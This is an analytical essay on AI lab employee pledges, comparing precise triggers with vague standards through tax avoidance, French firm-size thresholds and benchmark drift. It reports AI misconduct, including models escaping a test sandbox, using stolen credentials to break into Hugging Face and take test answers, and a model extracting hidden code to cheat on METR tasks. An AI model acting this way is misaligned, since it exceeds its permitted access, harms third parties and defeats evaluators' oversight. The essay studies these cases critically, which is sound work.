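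The published terms are fairly clear about much of what the evaluators will get. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers.

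Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. thezvi writes that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's, though he is glad the work is happening and thinks it could lead to something better.

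The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October agree that the company has retreated from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were having such conversations, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI sees the agreements differently. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, promises evaluators "deep access" and some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, model checkpoints and monitoring systems. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. It says the terms have to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has yet to standardise such arrangements.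 OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and thezvi noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge.

Had OpenAI staff promised to stop work if the company broke its September pledge, some would have said in November that the trigger was met. Others could reasonably have answered that Altman had never said how soon the evaluators would receive full access, and that a careful company would begin with a pilot. They might also have asked which employee he had in mind, since a security engineer and a recruiter can see very different things. The reported wording also varies, with thezvi writing of "employee-level" access and Mother Jones quoting the looser "employee-like".

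More evidence would settle few of these questions, because the two sides largely accept the same terms and disagree about what counts as keeping the promise. In October, METR had proposed a somewhat firmer test, under which evaluators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee "studying similar questions would typically have". This test at least specifies which kind of employee to compare evaluators with. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

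### Was the Hugging Face break-in "critical"?

OpenAI has pledged to pause development at "critical", the highest risk tier in its safety policies, until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside safety experts believed the July break-in at Hugging Face may have crossed that threshold. As of 29 July, when she wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

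The experts had strong facts to cite. By OpenAI's own account, two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they took the answers to the test they were taking. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the attack involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

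OpenAI replied that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. It described the unreleased model as a research prototype never intended for the public, and said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. This addressed the fear that the company was about to sell a dangerous product, but not the question of whether the model had reached the critical tier. An employee could regard locking the prototype away as the sort of control the policy was meant to produce, while a colleague could point out that the company had promised to pause development and had only shelved one model.

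A signatory judging the episode for herself would have had a lot to consider. Not For Private Gain lists the decisions that OpenAI staff had to make, from how to test and supervise a model of unknown ability to how quickly to resume after a partial fix. The investigation that followed left some doubt. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

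"Critical" may be a safer trigger word than "reckless" because it comes from a written company policy with a stated consequence. But the company decides whether its own threshold has been crossed, and in July it was slow to announce an answer. Signatories who adopted the company's term without naming somebody else to apply it would have had to wait for their employer's decision or argue among themselves.

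### Does vagueness make a pledge stronger?

People who favour open wording can point to the July letter, whose cautious language drew signatures from employees with quite different views. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause. Some of them would surely not have signed a letter demanding a slowdown at a stated level of capability.

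Additional signatories can also help a pledge. Suppose a vague trigger gives each of the original 100 signatories a 50% chance of judging it met, so that the chance of at least 60 doing so is only 3%. The vague wording then attracts another 100 people who are warier of confrontation, each with a 10% chance of judging the trigger met. The expected number who judge it met rises from 50 to 60, and the chance of at least 60 rises to about 53%. If precise wording raised the original signatories' probability to 70% each, the chance would be 99% without any newcomers. The vague version also leaves about 140 signatories at work on the day of the strike, and the company could cite them as evidence that its conduct was acceptable.

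The other argument for vagueness is that a company will keep well away from a line it can't locate, as Posner's Soviet motorcyclists did. But if signatories judge independently, the requirement for 60 strikers gives even a vague standard a fairly definite boundary. There is almost no risk of a strike while half of them would object, and a strike is nearly certain once 70% would. Managers might learn where opinion stood from an anonymous staff survey and go as far as it allowed. Shared influences make the outcome much harder to foresee. The chance of reaching 60 strikers is then roughly 50% across the whole range in the table, which might well deter a cautious board. Signatories would face the same odds when deciding whether to walk out.

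Altman's September pledge is a small test of an open standard, although he made it himself and no employee had threatened to strike over it. OpenAI did admit outside evaluators and gave them more than token access to its systems. The wording of the pledge probably doesn't explain this, since ITPro attributes the move to political pressure after the summer's incidents. The company also did much less than its critics thought it had promised, and it could do so without admitting that it had broken its word.

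## How a company can keep to the letter of a precise trigger

A precise trigger leaves a company less to argue about, but managers can also see exactly which words they have to work around. They will normally know the wording, since a secret trigger can't deter anyone. Suppose signatories promise to stop work if their company releases a model that scores 80 or more on a named test without a published outside evaluation. The company could release a model that scores 79, or keep a higher-scoring one for its own use. Either might be evasion, which means keeping to the words of the trigger while doing what the signatories wrote it to prevent.

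### Creative compliance

Tax advisers and accountants have for decades helped clients avoid the effect of rules while keeping to their letter. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this creative compliance, drawing on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on joint research with Christopher Whelan into company accounts. A taxpayer who pays lawyers to rearrange a transaction until it falls outside a tax claims to be obeying the law, though the treasury loses the money just as it does when someone illegally carries undeclared cash abroad in a suitcase. The lawyers look for gaps, rigid definitions and thresholds, and exemptions that a client's affairs can be made to fit.

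One of her examples is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board. To avoid this, A would take half of B's shares and A's bank the other half, and each would appoint half the directors. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A won every vote even though B was not legally its subsidiary, and B's debts stayed out of A's accounts. When Parliament adopted a broader test of actual control in 1989, companies formed 50–50 joint ventures and claimed that neither partner was in control.

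Whether such a scheme is legal remains uncertain until a court rules on it, and McBarnet notes that companies often succeed simply because nobody contests their claim. Even a company that loses in court usually avoids the stigma of fraud, because it had an argument. A lab facing a pledge has an easier task, since it only has to persuade enough signatories to stay at work, and this may not be hard. In the experiment on household rules by Engelmann and colleagues, participants usually let conduct pass if it kept to a rule's words but defeated its purpose.

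The tax scholar David Weisbach explained in 1999 why avoidance does more damage than lawmakers might expect. Lawmakers may accept a rule that misclassifies an unusual transaction because few people make it. But once taxpayers learn that the rule taxes the transaction lightly, they arrange their affairs to produce it, and it stops being rare. People drafting a pledge could make the same mistake by leaving out releases to a few paying partners because labs seldom release models that way. The omission could then give labs a reason to start.

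### Staying just under the number

French employment law gives firms a reason to stay below 50 employees. At 50, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, establish a profit-sharing plan and take on several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax records for 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulges from about 46 employees, drops sharply between 49 and 50, and then stays below the earlier trend. US firms show no such bulge. The paper estimates that the duties cost French firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. A walkout by its researchers would probably cost an AI lab a good deal more, so the lab would have a stronger reason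 to stay below a threshold.

In the researchers' model, a manager compares the profit from stopping at 49 employees with the profit from the best larger size after paying for the duties. In their example, with a 1% labour tax and a small fixed cost, no firm chooses a size between 50 and 59. Firms that would have grown slightly past the threshold stay at 49, while those with much more to gain from growing choose 60 or more.

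A lab facing a trigger set at a score of 80 would make a similar comparison. If each point were worth $5 million to the company and it expected a walkout to cost $50 million, it would limit a model capable of scoring 85 to a score of 79, giving up $30 million. It would release a model capable of 95 at full strength, because limiting that one to 79 would cost $80 million. The threat would therefore be least effective for the most capable models, which may well be the ones that worry signatories most.

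Holding a model back is evasion only if the score falls but the danger doesn't. A lab that makes its model weaker has done some of what the signatories wanted, just as a French firm with 49 employees really is smaller. But suppose the test measures how well a model finds flaws in software. The company could leave that kind of task out of training while teaching the model to exploit flaws that other people have found. The model would score 79 and might be no safer than one that scored 85.

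Signatories who hold a company strictly to the number may also weaken their own case later. McBarnet describes a 1981 British prosecution over a set of group accounts. The directors had counted a business whose purchase was still incomplete, on the ground that they already controlled it in substance, and the court convicted them. After the case, the Department of Trade insisted that companies follow the specific definitions in the law. Companies then cited the case and the department's statement to argue that they were obliged to leave orphan subsidiaries out of their accounts. Similarly, if signatories walked out over a harmless model that scored 81 because the wording required it, the company could rely on the same wording when a dangerous model scored 79.

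### Giving the release another name

If a trigger covers "release of a frontier model without a system card", the safety report a developer publishes with a model, the company can avoid it by deciding that its model isn't a frontier model. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". By that description, the launch would not have set off the trigger.

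*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that the model introduced no new modalities, such as sound or images, and no new ways of interacting with it. Independent commentary at the time of the launch gave this some support. Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT* called none of OpenAI's recent releases "particularly frontier-shifting", since other models offered comparable performance for the money.

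However, Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1* on launch day that the new models scored higher on coding benchmarks than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. If a trigger had set a threshold between GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's scores on that test, GPT-4.1 would have exceeded it, whatever OpenAI called the model.

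"Frontier" can mean the best model overall, the best at any one task, or anything beyond what the same company has released before. A trigger that depends on the word therefore contains an open standard, even though the word sounds like a category that a signatory could check. The company is the first to apply that standard.

Google used a different label that spring to explain why it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It made the model available as an "experimental" version on 25 March 2025 and, within days, let people use it in its free chat app. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said Google considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that the company had already tested the model for safety. Google published a card in mid-April, about two months before it declared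 the model generally available in June.

OpenAI had denied that GPT-4.1 was the kind of model that needed a card, whereas Google accepted that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed one but disagreed with its critics about when. A trigger covering "general release without a model card" would never have been met, because Google published the card before general release. A trigger covering "making a model available to the public without a model card" would have been met on 25 March, because the public was using the model for about three weeks before the card came out.

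A lab could use "preview", "beta" or "limited release" in the same way as "experimental". Drafters may even supply the label themselves by exempting "research previews" so that small academic trials don't meet the trigger. McBarnet found that companies seek out exemptions and reorganise their affairs to fit them, and that they treat a regulator's silence as approval. If a lab's staff had accepted one public release as a preview, the lab could cite that when they objected to the next.

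### Moving the act outside the words

A company can also keep to the letter of a trigger by changing its conduct rather than the label. When the UK government proposed value added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in place and the students' hot water supply did not change. The new company bought the fuel, paid the tax, reclaimed it as a business and sold the institution hot water, which was not taxed.

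A trigger covering what "the company releases" would have a similar gap if a lab licensed its model to a partner and the partner released it. Signatories would see the model in public use, but their employer would not have released it. The lab could also use the model in-house to write code, run experiments or help train the next model without meeting the trigger.

Internal use can still harm outsiders, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. Nothing suggests that OpenAI ran that test in-house to avoid triggering anyone's commitment. Labs have to test models before releasing them, so a trigger limited to release can miss such harm even if everyone at the company acts in good faith.

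Tax authorities can amend their wording each time somebody gets round it, whereas signatories would have to draft a new trigger and persuade several hundred people to sign it while the company was already using the model. British employers once avoided national insurance contributions by paying part of a salary in shares. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, some employers in the financial sector switched to fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on one.

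### Choosing the measurement

A trigger may name a test and a score and still leave the company to choose how to run the test. Take a model that solves each problem 40% of the time on a single attempt. If the tester allows one attempt per problem, the model will score about 40. If the tester allows five and counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92, or 92 out of 100

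assuming that the attempts are independent. A company could report 40 against a threshold of 80 without falsifying anything, although a customer with a little patience would have the stronger system. Time limits matter in the same way, and so does access to tools such as a web browser.

A company can also repeat a test and choose which result to publish. Suppose a test has 100 problems and a model has an 82% chance of solving each. It will score below 80 about a quarter of the time by luck. If the company runs the test four times and publishes only the lowest result, the chance that the published score is below 80 rises to about 69%. Each run would be genuine, and a signatory who saw only the published score would have no reason to doubt it.

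Even a count of employees depends on the method. French laws that apply from 50 employees use slightly different definitions of a firm's size. The main data used by Garicano and colleagues average four headcounts, taken on the last day of each quarter. When they measured full-time equivalents instead, the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees was smaller, probably because of how the records estimate part-time work. The choice of measure can therefore change which firms appear to be over the line, even if no firm cheats.

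### Evasion and honest classification

No reported employee pledge covered GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so neither company could have been evading one. The two cases show that ordinary product labels could leave a plausible trigger unmet, but not that either company chose its label for that purpose. Both companies gave reasons that a well-meaning manager could have believed, and Google published its model card sooner than its own explanation required.

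Sol Picciotto raises a more general objection in *Constructing Compliance*. Accusing people of following the letter of a rule and ignoring its spirit implies that everyone agrees on what the rule requires. His account of international taxation describes competing views of which country may fairly tax what. The objection applies more to "frontier" than to a score of 80, because OpenAI's critics and its safety staff may have meant different things by the word.

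To prove intent, signatories would need something like an internal message showing that managers changed a model's classification after learning what the original one would require. Outside evidence seldom shows this. The French figures show that many firms stay small because of the law, but a particular firm with 49 employees may just have had enough work for 49. Researchers could see the pattern because they had records of a very large number of firms. With only a handful of frontier labs and a few major releases a year, a single model that scored 79 would not prove intent.

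Companies can also manufacture evidence of good faith. In one British tax case, the scheme consisted of loans and share deals that cancelled out, and the judges remarked that it had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". According to McBarnet, tax planners responded by changing the timescale of later schemes and building in business purposes, which they recorded through what one interviewee called "careful minuting". A lab could hold a meeting about customer feedback before labelling a launch as a preview. Signatories who had promised to act only against deliberate evasion would then have to agree on the lab's motives, which is harder than agreeing on whether a release was reckless.

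### Do standards leave more room for strategy?

Most of the opportunities for evasion so far have come from precise wording, although a vague word such as "frontier" also gives a company room to evade. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a kind of strategic behaviour that rules prevent and standards allow. In its example, a regulator wants banks to hold more capital, but only where the public benefit exceeds the cost to the banks, which only the banks know. Under a standard, the regulator tells the banks to take due care, watches what they do, and then decides how much was enough.

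Watching can teach the regulator something about their costs. But a single large bank knows that the regulator is watching, and it can do little so as to appear to have high costs. The figures from one of their examples, multiplied by 100, show how this might work. Extra capital is worth 50 to the public and costs a bank 10 if its costs are low or 100 if they are high. Now add a cost of 45, which is not in their example, for any bank that has to change course later. If the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the bank's costs are low, it should require the capital in advance, because the expected gain is

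0.9 × (50 − 10) + 0.1 × (50 − 100) = 31

Under a standard, a low-cost bank can do nothing until the regulator judges its conduct. By then, correcting that conduct would cost 10 + 45 = 55 for a benefit of 50. A regulator that weighs costs against benefits will leave the bank alone, and the bank knows this from the start.

AI labs could exploit an open standard in much the same way. If a pledge requires "adequate outside evaluation", managers can say that a thorough evaluation would take six months, and most signatories won't know whether three weeks would do. The company can release the model after a thin evaluation and wait for customers to build products on it. Signatories then have to decide whether the evaluation was poor enough to justify withdrawing a model that other businesses depend on. Some who would have insisted on a better evaluation before the release will decide it is too late.

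When there are many small banks, none of them can influence the requirement by its own behaviour, and the regulator can learn from what they do collectively. In Kotowski and colleagues' example with a low cost of changing course, the standard then produces a gain of 7.6 on the same scale, and the best rule produces none. Frontier AI has only a few companies, each large enough to affect what people regard as normal practice, so the single-bank case is the closer comparison. Even in that case, though, they find that a standard can do better than a rule when the cost of changing course is neither low nor very high. In their model the bank then starts out careful, and only a bank with high costs finds it worthwhile to cut back.

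The argument that rules are immune to strategic posturing assumes that a regulator can verify what banks do and enforce its rules perfectly, and a pledge can't meet those assumptions. The argument also explicitly leaves out the rule avoidance that Weisbach described in 1999. A rule stops the company from influencing, after it has acted, where the line falls, but the company can still relabel the release or choose a convenient test.

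A company can also benefit from private information before anyone signs a rule. Its managers may already know that their next model will score about 78 while drafters at other labs are still debating whether to set the threshold at 75 or 80. An executive could then praise 80 as the responsible choice without giving anything up. Signatories are better placed than most regulators to notice this because some of them run the tests, but confidentiality may keep those employees from warning colleagues at other companies.

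## How precise triggers and open standards go out of date

A precise trigger can fail even if no company tries to evade it, because AI keeps changing after the drafters fix the wording. Models may outgrow the named test, the test score may stop tracking the danger the drafters feared, or labs may change how they work until a word in the trigger covers something else. An open standard ought to last longer, but people's idea of what is reckless also changes.

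### How long a threshold lasts

Much of the public debate about AI progress uses the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, one of the organisations now evaluating models at OpenAI. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, and often finishes them much faster.

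*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. If growth continues at a steady rate, drafters can estimate how long a threshold will last before ordinary progress reaches it:

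life of threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

Suppose the drafters choose a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, when the best models reach 5 hours. That threshold is eight times higher, or three doublings away. Models will reach it in 12 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 21 months if it doubles every seven.

The four-month estimate would have been about right for a pledge written in late 2025. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, at a little over five hours, before a March correction lowered METR's recent figures. A year after the release, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the organisers had taken six months to agree on the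 wording and collect signatures, half the time before models reached the threshold would have passed before the pledge took effect.

Drafters gain little time by raising the threshold. Doubling it to 80 hours only makes it last four months longer, which is one doubling time. To last three years at that pace, it would have to be 2,560 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and nobody has a set of tasks that could measure that.

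The threshold works as intended if a model with a 40-hour horizon really is dangerous. But drafters who chose 40 hours because it sounded remote would see an ordinary release meet their trigger within a year.

### Tests that stop measuring

A trigger based on improvement over the previous best score doesn't work for a test scored as a percentage, because the score can't go above 100. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. Every strong new model would now meet a trigger set at 80%, and no model could meet one that required a score ten points above the previous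 best.

Epoch had also found errors in many FrontierMath questions and, in June 2026, replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Signatories whose trigger named only "FrontierMath Tier 4" would have had to agree on which set they meant.

METR's tasks also have a ceiling. Even after METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. In May it added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A horizon that doubles every four months takes more than five months to grow from 16 hours to 40, so signatories waiting for a 40-hour model would have had no reliable measurement for the last part of that year.

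The scoring method can matter more than the shortage of long tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon two other ways. The last column below applies the formula to a 40-hour trigger, assuming a four-month doubling time.

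| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | A 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | About 7 months away |
| Discards them | 71 hours | Met about 3 months earlier |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Met at least 11 months earlier |

METR considered none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the trigger could have been a year away or about to be met. OpenAI had not manipulated the test, and METR disclosed everything that mattered, yet signatories could have argued about the result for weeks. Someone who wanted to know how much useful work the model could do would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about models that break out of their restrictions might think the cheating was the most important finding.

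In November METR published results from a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. The new tasks should improve the measurements, but a trigger that names METR's time horizon now refers to different tasks from the ones its signatories had in mind.

### Measures that drift away from the danger

Signatories may fear that AI will soon do most AI research, and use the time horizon as a stand-in because it is published. But real work has turned out to be much harder for AI than the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. By then, models were succeeding about half the time on benchmark tasks that take a person a working week.

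In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his calculation, estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, even after he raised OpenAI's real-task figure to allow for vague or impossible tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project and therefore slower than its regular staff, but Naam says this was expected to account for a factor of ten at most.

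Other evidence supports his view of the kind of work involved. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A 40-hour trigger would therefore be over-inclusive for signatories who care about automated research, but less so for those worried about hacking, because breaking into a computer system has a checkable result.

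A trigger based on training compute can go out of date by missing more capable models. Each new flagship model had generally used more compute than the one before, so a drafter could reasonably treat compute as a measure of capability. Then Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from training a larger one. A trigger covering "any model trained with more compute than GPT-4.5" would have missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, which would make compute track capability again for a while.

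Safety test scores may also become less informative as models get better at telling when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects safety tests to become more misleading over time. A trigger based on bad behavior in testing would then be met less often, even if models were not becoming safer.

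### Words that change as labs change

Labs can also change the meaning of a trigger by changing how they work. A few years ago, most people would have taken "deployment" to mean giving customers access to a model. OpenAI's system cards now have a section on "internal deployment", because its staff use its models heavily and that use carries risks. If an employee promised to stop work over "deployment without an outside evaluation" with only customers in mind, a colleague's routine use of a new coding agent could meet the trigger.

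The word "release" has kept its meaning, but a trigger limited to release now misses more of what matters than it used to. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run them with vastly more computing power than outsiders can use. The trigger could have weakened without any lab planning it.

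### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Since 2024, Anthropic has been publicly revising a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, so both the wording and the consequence of meeting a threshold have changed.

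Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in October 2024, set a threshold for AI that does AI research. A model would meet it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up progress. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes an earlier checkpoint, a model that could do a wide range of software tasks taking two to eight hours. At that point the company would start testing for the full threshold and specify the safeguards in more detail. Ten months later METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is within that range.

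In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the ability to replace an entry-level researcher as the lower threshold. The higher one is two years of average growth in effective training compute within a single year. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation, and the policy estimates that it grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so the higher threshold is growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. The work of an entry-level researcher changes once everybody at the company uses AI to write code, so the lower threshold is less concrete than it sounds. It is unclear whether a model has to replace a researcher of 2024 or a current one.

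In version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. The two differ because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April, and called the change a clarification.

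The new wording has a clear advantage over a 40-hour limit because steady exponential progress will carry models past any fixed level but will never meet a threshold that requires the pace to double. Its disadvantage is that somebody has to measure the pace and decide how much of any increase AI caused.

In its February risk report, Anthropic judged the danger from automated research to be very low, citing a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July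 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Readers could not check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

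The choice of baseline also matters. METR compared the current pace with the pace in 2024 and 2025, but the February wording of the policy referred to 2018 to 2024. If progress had already sped up by 2024, as the paper that introduced time horizons suggested, then twice the 2024–2025 pace is more than twice the 2018–2024 pace.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

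Signatories who had promised to act when "a model meets Anthropic's AI research threshold" would have stayed at work, while those who had written "when Anthropic meets its threshold" would have had to act. Both groups would also have needed to specify a version of the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July. A pledge tied to the latest version would have let their employer rewrite the trigger, while one tied to the version they signed under might have bound them to a definition that Anthropic had already found unclear.

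### Braithwaite's case for principles

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite accepted that rules give more certainty than principles where conduct is simple and stable and little money is involved, but argued that principles give more certainty where it is complex, changing and lucrative. His principles are close to what lawyers call standards, and by certainty he meant that people applying the same law to the same facts would reach the same answer.

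Part of his explanation is that regulators add a rule for each gap that advisers find, until nobody can predict which rule an official will apply. His best evidence came from nursing homes. American inspectors had more than 500 federal requirements to check, most of them specific. No inspector could check them all, so each concentrated on a different selection. Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, on matters such as whether a home was homelike, and their ratings were more consistent.

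Frontier AI is complex, changing and lucrative, so his argument deserves weight. It applies less to a single pledge, whose one or two rules signatories can easily check in full, than to a pledge that is revised over time. If thresholds last a year, signatories must keep replacing them, and after three or four rounds they might be unsure which version bound them or which of their colleagues had signed it.

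The Australian inspectors also had advantages that signatories lack. They inspected many homes and discussed what they saw with staff, residents and one another, which gave them a chance to develop a common idea of what "homelike" meant. Braithwaite thought principles worked best with this kind of continuing conversation. Signatories who first discussed "reckless deployment" after an incident would not have had it. If they met every month to discuss recent releases, their situation would be more like the inspectors', and they would notice sooner if their views were diverging.

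### How "reckless" changes

A whole group can change its mind together, even with regular discussion. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, but because the shuttles returned safely, the engineers came to accept damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

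Something similar could happen at AI companies. In July 2026 several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have taken OpenAI to the "critical" level, at which it had promised to pause. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which it classed as critical for cybersecurity. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the "high" level for AI self-improvement. thezvi, usually a severe critic, thought capability at that level was to be expected and praised the company for admitting it.

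OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and the release may well have been careful. An employee who would have called it reckless in July but no longer did might find it hard to tell whether she had changed her mind because the safeguards had improved or because she had got used to critical models.

Suppose that signatories call a release reckless if it is at least 50% riskier than the one before, and that each release is 20% riskier than the last. No release meets the trigger, yet the tenth after signing is about six times as risky as the one in use at signing (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If signatories instead compare each release with the one in use at signing, the third meets the trigger (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

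Fixing the date of comparison would slow this kind of ageing, provided that the signatories recorded what labs were doing on that date. It could also tie them to practices that later seem careless. Few people objected in 2024 when a lab gave outside evaluators no access to its unreleased models, but if every major company gives them access by 2028, signatories may reasonably call it reckless to refuse.

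## Readable AI reasoning: one red line in three wordings

Even with a fixed date of comparison, signatories still have to decide which feature of a model to compare, and a dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows how much that choice matters. In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes him alongside Peter Wildeford, who called OpenAI's choice "potentially reckless".

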